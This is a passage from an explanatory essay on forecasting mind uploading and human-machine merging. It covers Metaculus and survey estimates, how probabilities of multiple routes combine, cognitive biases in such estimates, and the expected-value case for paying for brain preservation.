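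Metaculus users don't seem to expect AGI to speed everything up tenfold either. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4 percent a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but far short of a tenfold acceleration. A low chance of uploading is consistent with expecting growth like that.

Still, a forecaster has to allow for the possibility that progress is much faster. Suppose you give a 20 percent chance to a tenfold acceleration of brain research, with a 22 percent chance of uploading if it happens and 1 percent if it doesn't. Your forecast should be

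0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.052,

or about 5 percent. If you think the acceleration has a 60 percent chance, you get about 14 percent. To end up at 1 percent, you have to be nearly certain either that the acceleration won't happen or that it won't help with emulation.

The forecast of 1 percent was also hard to reconcile with the site's own dates. If AGI arrives around the end of 2030 and uploading has only a 1 percent chance in the following five years, almost all of the one-in-four chance of emulation by January 2042 has to fall in the six years after that. The yearly chance would have to jump more than twentyfold at the end of 2035 for no obvious reason. With 4.5 percent, it has to rise only about fourfold, which could easily happen as AI improves and laboratories expand. So 1 percent was probably too low, and 4.5 percent is defensible for someone who shares Erdil's doubts about an explosion.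 Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo about AI should give a higher figure, unless they think laboratory work will take most of the time.

All these figures assume that humanity survives, because Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), the series that contains the question, tells forecasters to suppose that AGI hasn't caused human extinction unless a question says otherwise. Metaculus users give extinction within five years of AGI only a 1 percent chance, so this assumption barely changes their forecast. But *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, which announced the series, put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at around 60 percent. If extinction had a 60 percent chance within those five years, the unconditional chance of uploading would fall from 4.5 to 1.8 percent.

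### Few forecasters and weak incentives

Between late 2025 and 2026, the number of people forecasting uploading after AGI rose from 76 to 85, while the forecast more than quadrupled. Developments in AI may have changed many people's minds, or a few new forecasters may have submitted higher numbers. The group is so small that the change alone isn't strong evidence for either explanation.

Forecasts from smaller groups are less consistent. In one play-money market, *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed*, about ten traders put the chance of uploading before 2040 at 10 percent. In another, *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer*, about six traders put the chance before 2045 at 42 percent. Five extra years can hardly explain a fourfold difference, especially since the second market also requires experts to endorse the claim that the person's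 consciousness has been transferred. With so few traders, one enthusiast can move the forecast with a little play money.

Long-range questions also offer forecasters almost no reward for being right. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2300. It could resolve sooner if emulation happens, but a forecaster who expects it never to happen will not live to receive the points. The focus week post recommends deferring to the site's combined forecast on short-term geopolitics, but examining forecasters' reasoning on some long-term questions before giving their numbers much weight.

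Caviola and Saad tried a different incentive. They tied part of the participants' pay to how well they predicted other participants' answers, including their own group's median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040. This can reward people within weeks, but for knowing what others think rather than what will happen. The AI experts weren't very good at it, guessing 32 percent on average when their group's median was 50. The professional forecasters guessed 30 percent when theirs was 15.

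Forecasting sites can also distort very small probabilities. If a site accepts nothing below 1 percent, a person who believes the chance is one in 10,000 has to enter 1 percent, and the combined forecast can't fall below that. Metaculus must now accept lower numbers, because it displays 0.5 percent for uploading before AGI. Rounding can hide differences too. In November 2025, Metaculus displayed the chance that emulation would come first as 1 percent on one page and 1.3 percent on another.

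Even without a minimum, forecasters have little reason to be precise near zero. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If an event doesn't happen, someone who said 0.1 percent beats someone who said 1 percent by ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.009. Moving from 50 to 60 percent on an event that does happen gains 0.18, twenty times as much. A sensible forecaster trying to climb the rankings will therefore spend far more time on the second kind of question than on uploading.

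### Asking for a date or for a probability

The research group AI Impacts has tested how much the wording of a question affects forecasts. In surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, it asked some people for the years by which human-level AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. It asked others how likely human-level AI was to exist within a given number of years. The second group's answers implied later dates, although both groups were forecasting the same event.

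Changing the description of the event had a much larger effect. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The researchers probably pictured something different when they thought about whole jobs.

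An older poll, at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, had a similar result. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that 41 percent of respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, while only 21 percent said we would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. These answers can be consistent, since thought is narrower than intelligence as a whole, but anyone quoting the share of experts who say "never" could cite either figure.

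Müller and Bostrom also ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. The median answer was 2040 for a 50 percent chance of AI that could do most human professions, and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. Respondents could also answer "never", and 28 of the 170 did so for the 90 percent question. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out, so 2075 is the median only among respondents who named a year, and including the others would make it later.

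Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46 percent of respondents from AGI conferences included whole brain emulation, but none of those from the group of most cited AI researchers did.

The wording of the questions could explain part of the tension between the Metaculus forecasts. The one-in-four chance by 2042 comes from a question that asked for a date, and the 4.5 percent chance within five years of AGI comes from one that asked for a probability. People who name a date for the first emulation have to picture it happening, which may make it seem more likely, while people who give a probability can more easily picture it failing. If the surveys of AI researchers are a guide, the same people would have given a lower chance for 2042 if Metaculus had asked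 for it directly.

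## Several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: adding up unlikely paths

A forecaster can expect uploading to fail, expect implants that extend intelligence to fail too, and still think there is a fair chance that one of them will work. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge reasoned in this way about superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, and gave the number of possible routes as another reason for confidence. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. (The Metaculus median for the first general AI only just falls inside that window.)

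### Four routes, or five

Vinge listed these routes:

- Computers become "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network wakes up, together with its users, as a single superhuman mind.
- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, lists five routes to greater-than-human intelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: AI, whole brain emulation, biological improvement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. He argues that having several routes makes it more likely that at least one will lead to it.

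The same argument applies to both lists. Superhuman intelligence will not appear only if every route fails, and it is hard to be sure that they all will. If nobody can write an intelligent program, somebody might copy a brain, and if brains are too hard to copy, biologists might still produce smarter people.

This argument concerns superhuman intelligence of any kind, so it doesn't directly apply to merging with machines. An AI that outperformed everyone would prove Vinge right even if no human mind had merged with a machine. Bostrom's list contains two routes that could count as merging, brain-computer interfaces and the emulation of a particular person. Vinge's contains one clear candidate, the close link between people and computers, which he understood broadly. His suggested projects include chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, which are closer to Licklider's partnership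 at a desk than to an implant. We have to exclude AI from both lists, even though it is the route that has advanced fastest since 1993.

Vinge also noticed that three of his four routes, all except biology, depend largely on better computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, most participants expected hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, all three hardware-dependent routes could have failed together, and Vinge accepted that superhuman intelligence might never come.

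### What five unlikely routes add up to

Suppose an outcome has five routes, each with a 5 percent chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance that at least one succeeds. For independent routes with chances p₁ to pₙ, the formula is

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

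If the five routes either all succeed or all fail, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5 percent, the same as for a single route. If at most one can succeed, perhaps because the first success ends research on the others, the chances add up to 25 percent. However the routes are connected, the chance that at least one succeeds can't be lower than the chance of the most likely route or higher than the sum of all the chances.

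Real routes usually share some conditions and differ in others. Let c be the chance that a shared condition holds, and suppose that every route fails without it. If it holds, each of n routes independently has a chance r. Then

P(at least one succeeds) = c × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ).

| Chance of the shared condition | Each route's chance if it holds | Each route's overall chance | At least one of five succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
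| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Routes in every row have the same 5 percent chance of success, but the rows differ in how much of the doubt comes from a condition the routes share. When the shared condition has a 50 percent chance of being met, much of the doubt concerns the individual routes, so trying several helps almost as much as if they were independent. When it has a 10 percent chance, five routes bring the chance that at least one succeeds to 9.7 percent, and adding more cannot raise it above 10 percent.

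Adding the chances of the routes also gives the expected number of successes, whether or not the routes are independent. Hanson (2001), in *Fourteen Wild Ideas*, lists fourteen claims that many people think obviously unlikely, including uploads and cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later), and judges that at least a third are likely true. A reader who gave each claim a 5 percent chance would expect 0.7 of them to be true, compared with Hanson's five. Neither number gives the chance that at least one claim is true, because the claims are connected. For example, the claims that there are no aliens and that aliens came and left can hardly both be true.

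### What the routes to merging have in common

| Condition | Implant that extends intelligence | Gradual replacement of the brain | Upload from a scanned brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers understand how the brain works | Needed for the regions the implant connects to | Needed for every kind of neuron | Needed for every kind of neuron |
| Computation is enough for a mind | Not needed, since the brain stays | Needed if the person is to stay conscious | Needed only if the forecast requires a conscious upload |
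| No ban or catastrophe halts the research | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Only the last condition can block every route, including routes nobody has thought of yet. The need to understand the brain links the routes more loosely, because implants and uploads require different knowledge. The designers of an implant would have to learn how some part of the cortex represents an idea. The builders of an upload would have to learn how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, but they could copy the neurons faithfully without learning how the cortex represents ideas. Progress on either problem would probably help with the other, but wouldn't solve it.

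### Multiplying steps instead of adding routes

The physicist Michael Nielsen approached Vinge's essay from the opposite direction in 2011. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen reduced the prediction to three events. People build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years (A), those computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent (B), and the world changes beyond recognition (C). Since C requires B and B requires A,

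P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could assign to each event, rather than defending a single number. He thought that anyone who put A at 1 percent or 99 percent was claiming an insight into human thought that nobody has.

| Event | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| B, given A | 10–90% | 20–80% |
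| C, given B | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

So even a determined sceptic arrives at one chance in 500, which Nielsen describes as edging into serious territory.

One commenter objected that the result depends on how many steps Nielsen chose. For example, we could add a step between B and C, in which the new intelligences take any interest in the physical world. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, because the extra step only splits P(C given B) into two factors with the same product. The commenter answered that anyone following Nielsen's habits would give each new factor a range of 20 to 90 percent, which would change the range for that part of the chain from 20–90 percent to 4–81 percent. Nielsen is right about the probability, but people do assign ranges the way the commenter says. This is the multiple-stage fallacy that Yudkowsky described, and it threatens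 Nielsen's estimate as much as it threatens any forecast of brain emulation.

Another reader asked what stops the method from giving a respectable probability to anything we know little about, such as a teapot in space. Nielsen answered that a teapot orbiting Saturn deserves a very low probability because we know a lot about it. Very few spacecraft have gone there, and their engineers would have noticed the extra weight. This explains the teapot's low probability, but it doesn't justify assigning at least 10 percent to everything we understand less well. A forecaster who knows only that an invention seems unlikely can still consider how often such inventions have succeeded in the past.

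A bigger problem is that Nielsen's chain covers only one of Vinge's four routes, the one through AI. If the other three routes were independent and just as likely to succeed, the moderate range of 1 to 51 percent would become 5 to 94 percent. The chain also leaves out a branch of the AI route. As another commenter pointed out, software no smarter than a person could transform the economy if people could copy it without educating each copy and run it faster.

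Someone can therefore derive almost any probability from Vinge's essay, getting a small one by listing required steps or a large one by listing alternative routes.

### Steps within routes, and routes within an outcome

The safest order for a full forecast is to estimate the probability of the conditions the routes share, then multiply the probabilities of the remaining conditions within each route, and then combine the routes.

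Take the forecast that by the end of 2060 someone will have emulated a particular person's brain, or a device will have extended a healthy person's intelligence. With invented probabilities, imagine 1,000 possible futures:

1. A catastrophe or a ban halts the research in 200 of them. It continues in the other 800.
2. In 320 of the 800, researchers work out how the brain's circuits do what they do. In 480 they don't.
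3. In those 320, uploading still needs a scan of a whole brain (50 percent) and enough money and computing power to run the model (40 percent). Multiplying gives 20 percent.
4. An implant still needs to be safe enough for healthy people (50 percent) and to return its results in a form the brain can use (30 percent). Multiplying gives 15 percent.
5. All other routes together, including gradual replacement and anything nobody has thought of, get 5 percent.
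6. At least one route succeeds in 1 − 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 35 percent, of the 320 futures, which is 113.
7. In the 480 futures without that understanding, uploading fails. An implant might still work by trial and error, because brains can learn to use unfamiliar signals, so it gets 3 percent, or about 14 futures.

Uploading and implants each succeed in only about 6 percent of the 1,000 futures, and most people would call either one very unlikely. Together they account for 127 futures, or about 13 percent.

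The shared conditions make little difference here. Adding the overall chances of the three routes gives 14 percent, barely more than the answer that accounts for those conditions. Each route remains unlikely even if the research continues and researchers understand the brain, so two routes would rarely both succeed. The difference would be much larger for someone who believed that understanding the brain would make everything else easy, as in the lower rows of the earlier table, where extra routes add almost nothing.

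### How stories and lists change people's estimates

The formulas are only as accurate as the probabilities put into them, and people's estimates depend on how someone describes the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension of relations.

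The average answer was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. The two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone. Students made the same mistake with natural disasters, giving 2.2 percent to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1 percent to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

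Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a claim includes a plausible cause, people think about how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened, and this higher probability raises their estimate that both will happen. The claim that AI will decode the brain in the 2040s and that people will then upload themselves by 2060 may well sound more believable than the claim about uploading alone. Each added detail makes the story less probable even as it makes it more coherent. A story also follows one path at a time, so it tends to hide outcomes that could happen in many different ways, each of them unlikely.

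The way a list of routes is written can affect how likely each one seems. In *Fault Trees*, a reprint of research from 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) studied diagrams that sort the causes of a failure into branches. In one experiment, experienced mechanics divided 100 imaginary failures among seven branches of reasons why a car might not start, including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Other mechanics saw a version without three of the branches. They should have assigned the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but *Fault Trees* reports that people were quite insensitive to what was missing. People also judged a cause more important when it was split into two branches.

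Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people assign too little probability to the "all other" branch. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. All three could affect how people judge a list of routes to merging, especially one by a well-known expert.

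Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general account of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). People judge an event more probable when its description spells out the ways it could happen, and less probable when the alternative is described in more detail. "An implant, an upload or a gradual replacement" should therefore seem more likely than "some kind of merging", although the second includes the first. Spelling out the obstacles, such as a ban, a catastrophe, a lack of money or a brain too complicated to copy, should make merging seem less likely.

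People tend to underestimate outcomes that can come about in many ways, as Bar-Hillel's bets with marbles showed. The longer list may correct this mistake, or it may push their estimates too high. If a forecaster says 4 percent before seeing a list and 15 percent afterwards, at least one answer is wrong, but we can't tell which from the experiments.

### Checks on a list of routes

It helps to estimate the total before listing the routes. If your first guess for the 2060 forecast was 4 percent and the routes add up to 13 percent, you may have forgotten a route when you guessed, or given some step too high a probability once you had written it down. It is better to find the step or route that accounts for most of the gap and ask whether you still believe it than to split the difference, which would hide the problem.

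Counting cases also helps, which is why the worked example used 1,000 futures. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which can't be right because everyone in it also belongs to the first. That share fell to 25 percent when students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11 percent when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. Listing possibilities separately also inflates estimates less when people judge frequencies, according to *Support Theory*.

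A list of routes should always include an entry for those nobody has named, and the mechanics' answers suggest that most people will give that entry too low a probability. For instance, developers did not take the route that Kurzweil expected to lead to human-level AI. The probability should still be modest, because the unnamed routes depend on some of the same conditions as the named ones.

Forecasters can also ask which route will succeed *first*, with "none by 2060" as one of the answers. Only one answer can be right, so the probabilities must add up to 100 percent, and anyone who raises the probability for implants has to lower another. Caviola and Saad asked about the first digital mind this way. The median answers in their survey add up to 95 percent, which can happen even if each participant's answers added up to 100.

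### Six ways to keep a mind going

The same checks apply to lists in the press. MIT Technology Review's *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes six possible ways to keep a mind going, even beyond death, including transplanting a person's head, building conscious software copies called mindclones, freezing the brain, augmenting a living brain and uploading its memories. A reader who gave each of the six a 5 percent chance of working, and treated them as independent, would conclude that there is a 26 percent chance that at least one would work.

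That number depends on what "working" means. If the goal is for a person's mind to outlive their original body, a head transplant counts as a route. It has little in common with the others, since it needs surgeons who can reconnect a severed spinal cord and doesn't need a computer. Almost all of its chance of success would therefore add to the total.

That value looks very small. In 1970 the neurosurgeon Robert White put a monkey's head on another monkey's body. The animal lived for several hours and could move its eyes and mouth, but it couldn't control its new body because White had cut the spinal cord. In 2026 the Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero and colleagues in Moscow reported that they had cut the spinal cords of three pigs and rejoined them with a surgical sealant, and that all three pigs could then stand and walk unsteadily. Repairing a cut halfway along an animal's own spinal cord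 falls far short of connecting a brain to another body. Grégoire Courtine, a specialist in spinal rehabilitation, said no existing technology could do that.

Even a successful head transplant would not count as a merger with machines, because it joins the mind to another body, not to computing hardware. Mindclones, which the futurist Martine Rothblatt proposed in a 2014 book, are harder to classify. The magazine describes them as already available in unconscious form. If unconscious copies count, this route has already succeeded, so the chance that at least one route succeeds is 100 percent. If a mindclone has to continue a particular person's mind, it faces the same difficulty as the language model trained on a diary.

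Freezing a brain is only a step toward greater-than-human intelligence, because a frozen brain doesn't think. Somebody would have to upload or repair it before the person could benefit. Counting freezing and uploading as separate routes would count a success twice whenever a frozen brain was later uploaded.

Without head transplants, mindclones and freezing, at most three of the six paths are separate routes to merging. If each has an independent 5 percent chance, the total falls from 26 to 14 percent. The true total would be a little lower still, because augmenting a brain and uploading one both require researchers to understand much more about how brains work.

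### How success on one route changes the others

When routes share a condition, the success or failure of one is evidence about the rest. The table shows how that evidence should change the chance that a second route succeeds in three of the earlier cases, where every route starts at 5 percent.

| Chance of the shared condition | Second route at the start | After the first route succeeds | After the first route fails for good |
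| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (independent routes) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 2.6% |

A success has a much larger effect than a failure, because it proves that the shared condition holds, while a failure was likely anyway.

A forecaster who doesn't know what chance to give a shared condition can also use the table in reverse. They can ask what chance they would give an implant that extends intelligence if they learned that someone had uploaded a person. If their answer rises from 5 to 10 percent, they have been treating the two as though they shared a condition with a 5/10, or 50 percent, chance. If it rises to 50 percent, adding more routes to the list should raise the overall chance very little.

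AI is the one route on Vinge's list with a great deal of recent success, and its effect on the others is mixed. Vinge expected work on AI and work on linking humans with computers to help each other. AI has helped in medicine, where Harrell's speech implant relies on a trained neural network and language models. AI's progress has also removed much of the old worry that hardware would stay too weak for the computer-based routes. It has done less to show how the brain works, and implants and uploads both depend on that knowledge.

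Vinge also thought that extending human intelligence would probably be easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. So far, AI has been the easier of the two, and its success may make links between brains and computers less useful. The chess teams that Vinge proposed did compete in tournaments, and for some years a person with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs then became so strong that a human partner adds very little. If the same happens in other kinds of thinking, a person with an implant that works exactly as intended might still do no better than the AI alone.

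## Brain preservation: acting on a small probability

Several organisations will preserve a customer's brain on the chance that somebody can one day repair or emulate it. A dying person can't wait for better evidence, so they have to decide whether to act on a small probability. Few have chosen preservation. Harms reports in *Nectome* (2026) that the two biggest providers, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, have each preserved about 250 people in around 50 years.

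### Three ways to preserve a brain

The oldest method, cryopreservation, replaces much of the brain's water with a kind of antifreeze and cools the brain to as low as −196 °C, which turns the tissue into something like glass. The antifreeze also draws water out of cells, and the resulting shrinkage makes it hard to check whether the connections between neurons have survived. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* describes samples from a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples had shrunk severely, but they had no obvious ice damage and researchers could still find synapses.

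Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation starts by pumping a relative of formaldehyde through the blood vessels to bond the brain's proteins in place, followed by antifreeze and cooling. The method won prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation for a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018, because people could trace neurons through samples from all over each brain. No present technology can undo these bonds, so a customer is betting on emulation or on machines that can rebuild tissue molecule by molecule.

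The cheapest method uses the fixative alone and keeps the brain refrigerated. If the blood vessels have already closed, technicians remove the brain and soak it. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a case in which pathologists did this 20 hours after a woman's death. Synapses were still visible, but small holes ran through the tissue.

Delay is a problem for every method, because the brain's smallest vessels begin to close within minutes after the heart stops. Nectome's *Less Dead* sets a limit of 12 minutes, so the company accepts only customers who plan a medically assisted death. Future Timeline (2026) reports that Nectome's team could trace the wiring of pig brains preserved in time, though they recovered no brain activity. Nectome claims to have evidence that its method keeps all the information revival would need. When Harms visited in March 2026,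 the company had not yet performed the procedure on a human client.

### What practitioners expect

In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, which means preserving people in the hope of reviving them. They invited 46 practitioners between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. One question was how likely it was that each of three technologies would ever be able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier.

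| Technology | Average probability | Respondents who expect it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole brain emulation | 62% | 15 |
| Machines that rebuild the brain molecule by molecule | 53% | 2 |
| Tiny robots that repair cells in place | 23% | 5 |

The respondents had to assume that technology had advanced far enough to settle the matter and that the preservation organisations had survived until then, so these figures are not a customer's chances of coming back. The word "any" also means one unusually well-preserved person would be enough.

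In another question, closer to a customer's situation, respondents imagined that they or someone they knew would die within a month, and estimated the chance that each of eleven problems would by itself prevent revival. The average estimate was 38 percent for preservation being inadequate even under ideal conditions, 36 percent for dying too far from a provider, 35 percent for a badly performed procedure, 33 percent for the organisation failing and 32 percent for human extinction.

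If the eleven problems were independent, the average answers would imply about a 1.9 percent chance of avoiding all of them. McKenzie and colleagues warn against multiplying the answers because the problems are connected, like the conditions for emulation. Such connections normally make the true chance higher than the product, and here it could be as high as 62 percent, the chance of avoiding the most likely problem.

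But the question asked for the chance of each problem if everything else worked out, which reverses the correction. A case that has gone well in ten respects is more likely than average to go well in the eleventh. Respondents who took the question literally would already have included that advantage in their answers, so multiplying the answers would count it repeatedly and make the result too high. Nobody knows how the respondents read the question, so their answers are compatible with any probability from less than 2 percent to 62 percent.

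Practitioners were more cautious about preservation that doctors could prove works by reversing it. Eleven of 20 gave at least even odds that someone would achieve this in a whole laboratory animal by 2050. For a human patient, 15 of 19 gave even odds by 2100, but 14 of 20 thought the odds would not reach 90 percent until after 2100, if ever.

### What neuroscientists expect

In a late 2024 survey, published in 2025 as *What are memories made of?*, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists a narrower question: how likely is it that a brain preserved by the aldehyde method would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories? The answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, with few near the median of 41 percent.

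The median estimate was a 40 percent chance that someone could in theory build an emulation from such a brain, rising to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the living brain's activity. Customers don't get such recordings. The questions also assumed a laboratory animal and a perfect procedure, so the chance should be lower for a person who dies unexpectedly at home.

Some evidence suggests that memories depend on lasting structure. *Structural brain preservation* points out that surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, roundworms trained before freezing still showed what they had learned after thawing, though nobody has independently replicated the experiment. In both cases the brain restarted itself, so neither shows that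 anyone could read a memory from a brain that will never restart.

### Who answers such surveys

Like Caviola and Saad's survey about digital minds, the practitioner survey probably reached too few sceptics, and several of its authors work for preservation companies or own shares in them. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The neuroscientists' invitation mentioned only memory, so it gave enthusiasts for preservation no special reason to reply. But only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the others responded, and about a quarter of those gave up before the end. Some may have stopped when they reached the questions about preserved brains. (Two of the practitioner survey's authors, Andrew McKenzie and Emil Kendziorra, also worked on this one.)

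Both surveys asked whether long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly. About 81 percent of the practitioners agreed, compared with 70.5 percent of the neuroscientists. The practitioners' views about the brain are therefore not very different from the neuroscientists', and any excess optimism may come from something else, such as trust in organisations like their own.

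Mild optimism about every step can greatly inflate the final estimate. If the true chance of avoiding each of the eleven problems is a tenth lower than the practitioners think, the overall chance falls from 1.9 percent to 0.6 percent, because 0.9¹¹ is about 0.31.

### When a small chance is worth paying for

Let p be the chance that preservation works, V the value of success to the customer, and C the cost. The expected-value test is to pay if

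p × V > C,

or, dividing by p and C, if V/C > 1/p. With p at 2 percent, 1/p is 50, so success has to be worth more than 50 times the cost. The table applies this to prices that Harms reports and to one from Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services*.

| Service | Price | Value of success needed if p is 2% | Lowest acceptable p if success is worth $10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 | $1.4 million | 0.28% |
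| Sparks, brain only | $45,000 | $2.25 million | 0.45% |
| Alcor, whole body | $200,000 | $10 million | 2% |
| Nectome, full price | $250,000 | $12.5 million | 2.5% |

The services differ in p, so the cheapest isn't necessarily the best. Nectome costs $205,000 more than Sparks. For someone who values success at $10 million, the difference is worth paying only if Nectome raises p by more than about two percentage points.

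The provider Tomorrow Bio says on its website that signing up "is a rational decision". It can be, for a customer with a high enough p and V. But C includes more than the price, since a planned death may deprive someone of their last weeks of life and take them far from home. V must also average the bad futures with the good ones. If three in four revivals would be worth $5 million to you and the fourth would be worth minus $5 million, V is $2.5 million. Nectome asks its clients whether they would rather be cremated than come under someone else's control. Choosing cremation lowers p a little but removes some of the worst outcomes.

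Life insurance makes preservation affordable without changing the test much. Harms pays about $250 a year for a policy that pays out $250,000 on death before 2042. The premium is a thousandth of the payout, and the chance of needing the money in a given year is also roughly one in a thousand.

### A probability known only roughly

Nobody can defend a figure as exact as 2 percent for p, the chance of revival. *Questioning assumptions* reports that opinions on this chance vary widely, and that some people think revival is almost inevitable. If we can say only that p lies between 0.01 and 10 percent, with each of the three tenfold bands in that range equally likely, we can picture 3,000 possible worlds, 1,000 in each band. Within each band, p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

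| Band | Average p in the band | Worlds in which preservation works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.4% | 4 |
| 1% to 10% | 3.9% | 39 |

Preservation works in about 43 of the 3,000 worlds, or 1.4 percent, and 39 of those are in the top band. If p is spread this way between a and b, its average is (b − a)/ln(b/a).

The test should use the average probability because you pay C whether or not preservation works but receive V only if it does. Using the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, about 0.3 percent, would require success to be worth over 300 times the cost, rather than the roughly 70 times required with the average.

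The high end therefore deserves most of the scrutiny. Learning that p was below 1 percent would lower the average from 1.4 to 0.2 percent, while learning that it was above 0.1 percent would raise the average only to 2.1 percent. An enthusiast can raise the average without any evidence by stretching the range upwards. Raising the top from 10 to 20 percent nearly doubles the average, while extending the bottom to 0.001 percent lowers it by only a quarter.

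### Whether the person who wakes is the person who paid

A working emulation of your brain might not be you. That doubt lowers V but doesn't change p, so two people can agree about the technology and still make opposite decisions about paying for preservation.

Chalmers gives one argument that an uploaded copy of your brain would not be you and one that it would. First, suppose a scanner copies your brain without harming it and a computer runs the copy. You are still sitting in the chair, so the copy seems to be someone else, and it is hard to see how destroying the original during the scan could turn the copy into you. Now suppose engineers replace 1 percent of your brain each month with equivalent circuits. You surely survive the first month, and no later month seems to be the one in which you die, so you should still exist after 100 months. Speed shouldn't affect whether you survive, so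 you should also survive if the replacement happens faster.

Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest kind, but brain preservation normally leads to destructive uploading. Repairing the original brain's cells would avoid most of the difficulty, though the practitioners thought this much less likely to work.

Schneider argues in the 2019 book *Artificial You* that even a living person who merges with AI may not survive. Enthusiasts often hold that a person is a pattern of information. But a large enhancement changes the pattern, and someone could run the same pattern on two computers at once, although one person can't be two people. Defenders can reply that a child's pattern also changes enormously by middle age, and we don't say the child has died. They would still need to explain which changes a person can survive, and Schneider advises humility about the answer before risking one's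 life on it.

In *Replication Ethics*, Adrian Kent compares the problem to fatherhood. Before anyone understood genetics, a reasonable person might have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people care about. A future science of consciousness might also reveal a further fact about personal identity, but too late to help anyone choosing now.

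Of the 22 practitioners, 16 at least leaned towards regarding emulation as genuine revival, and five leaned the other way. Asking the emulation wouldn't settle the question because, as one respondent pointed out, a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic about having survived, whether or not the person had survived.

To include identity in the test, let q be your credence that the revived being would be you, S the value of your own survival, and W the value you place on a being that is merely like you. Then

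V = q × S + (1 − q) × W.

Suppose that S is $4 million and p is 2 percent. If you have no doubts about identity, preservation has an expected value of $80,000, well above the $45,000 that Sparks charges. If q is one half and W is zero, the expected value falls to $40,000, and preservation is not worth the price. If you would also be glad for someone with your memories to exist, and put W at $1 million, the expected value rises to $50,000, and preservation is worth the price again. The forecast of the technology is the same in all three cases.

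### When a probability is too small to count

Nectome describes its service as "a non-Pascal's wager version of cryonics". The French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because an infinite reward outweighs any finite stake, however small the chance of winning. A preservation enthusiast could similarly argue that a billion years of happy life is worth any price.

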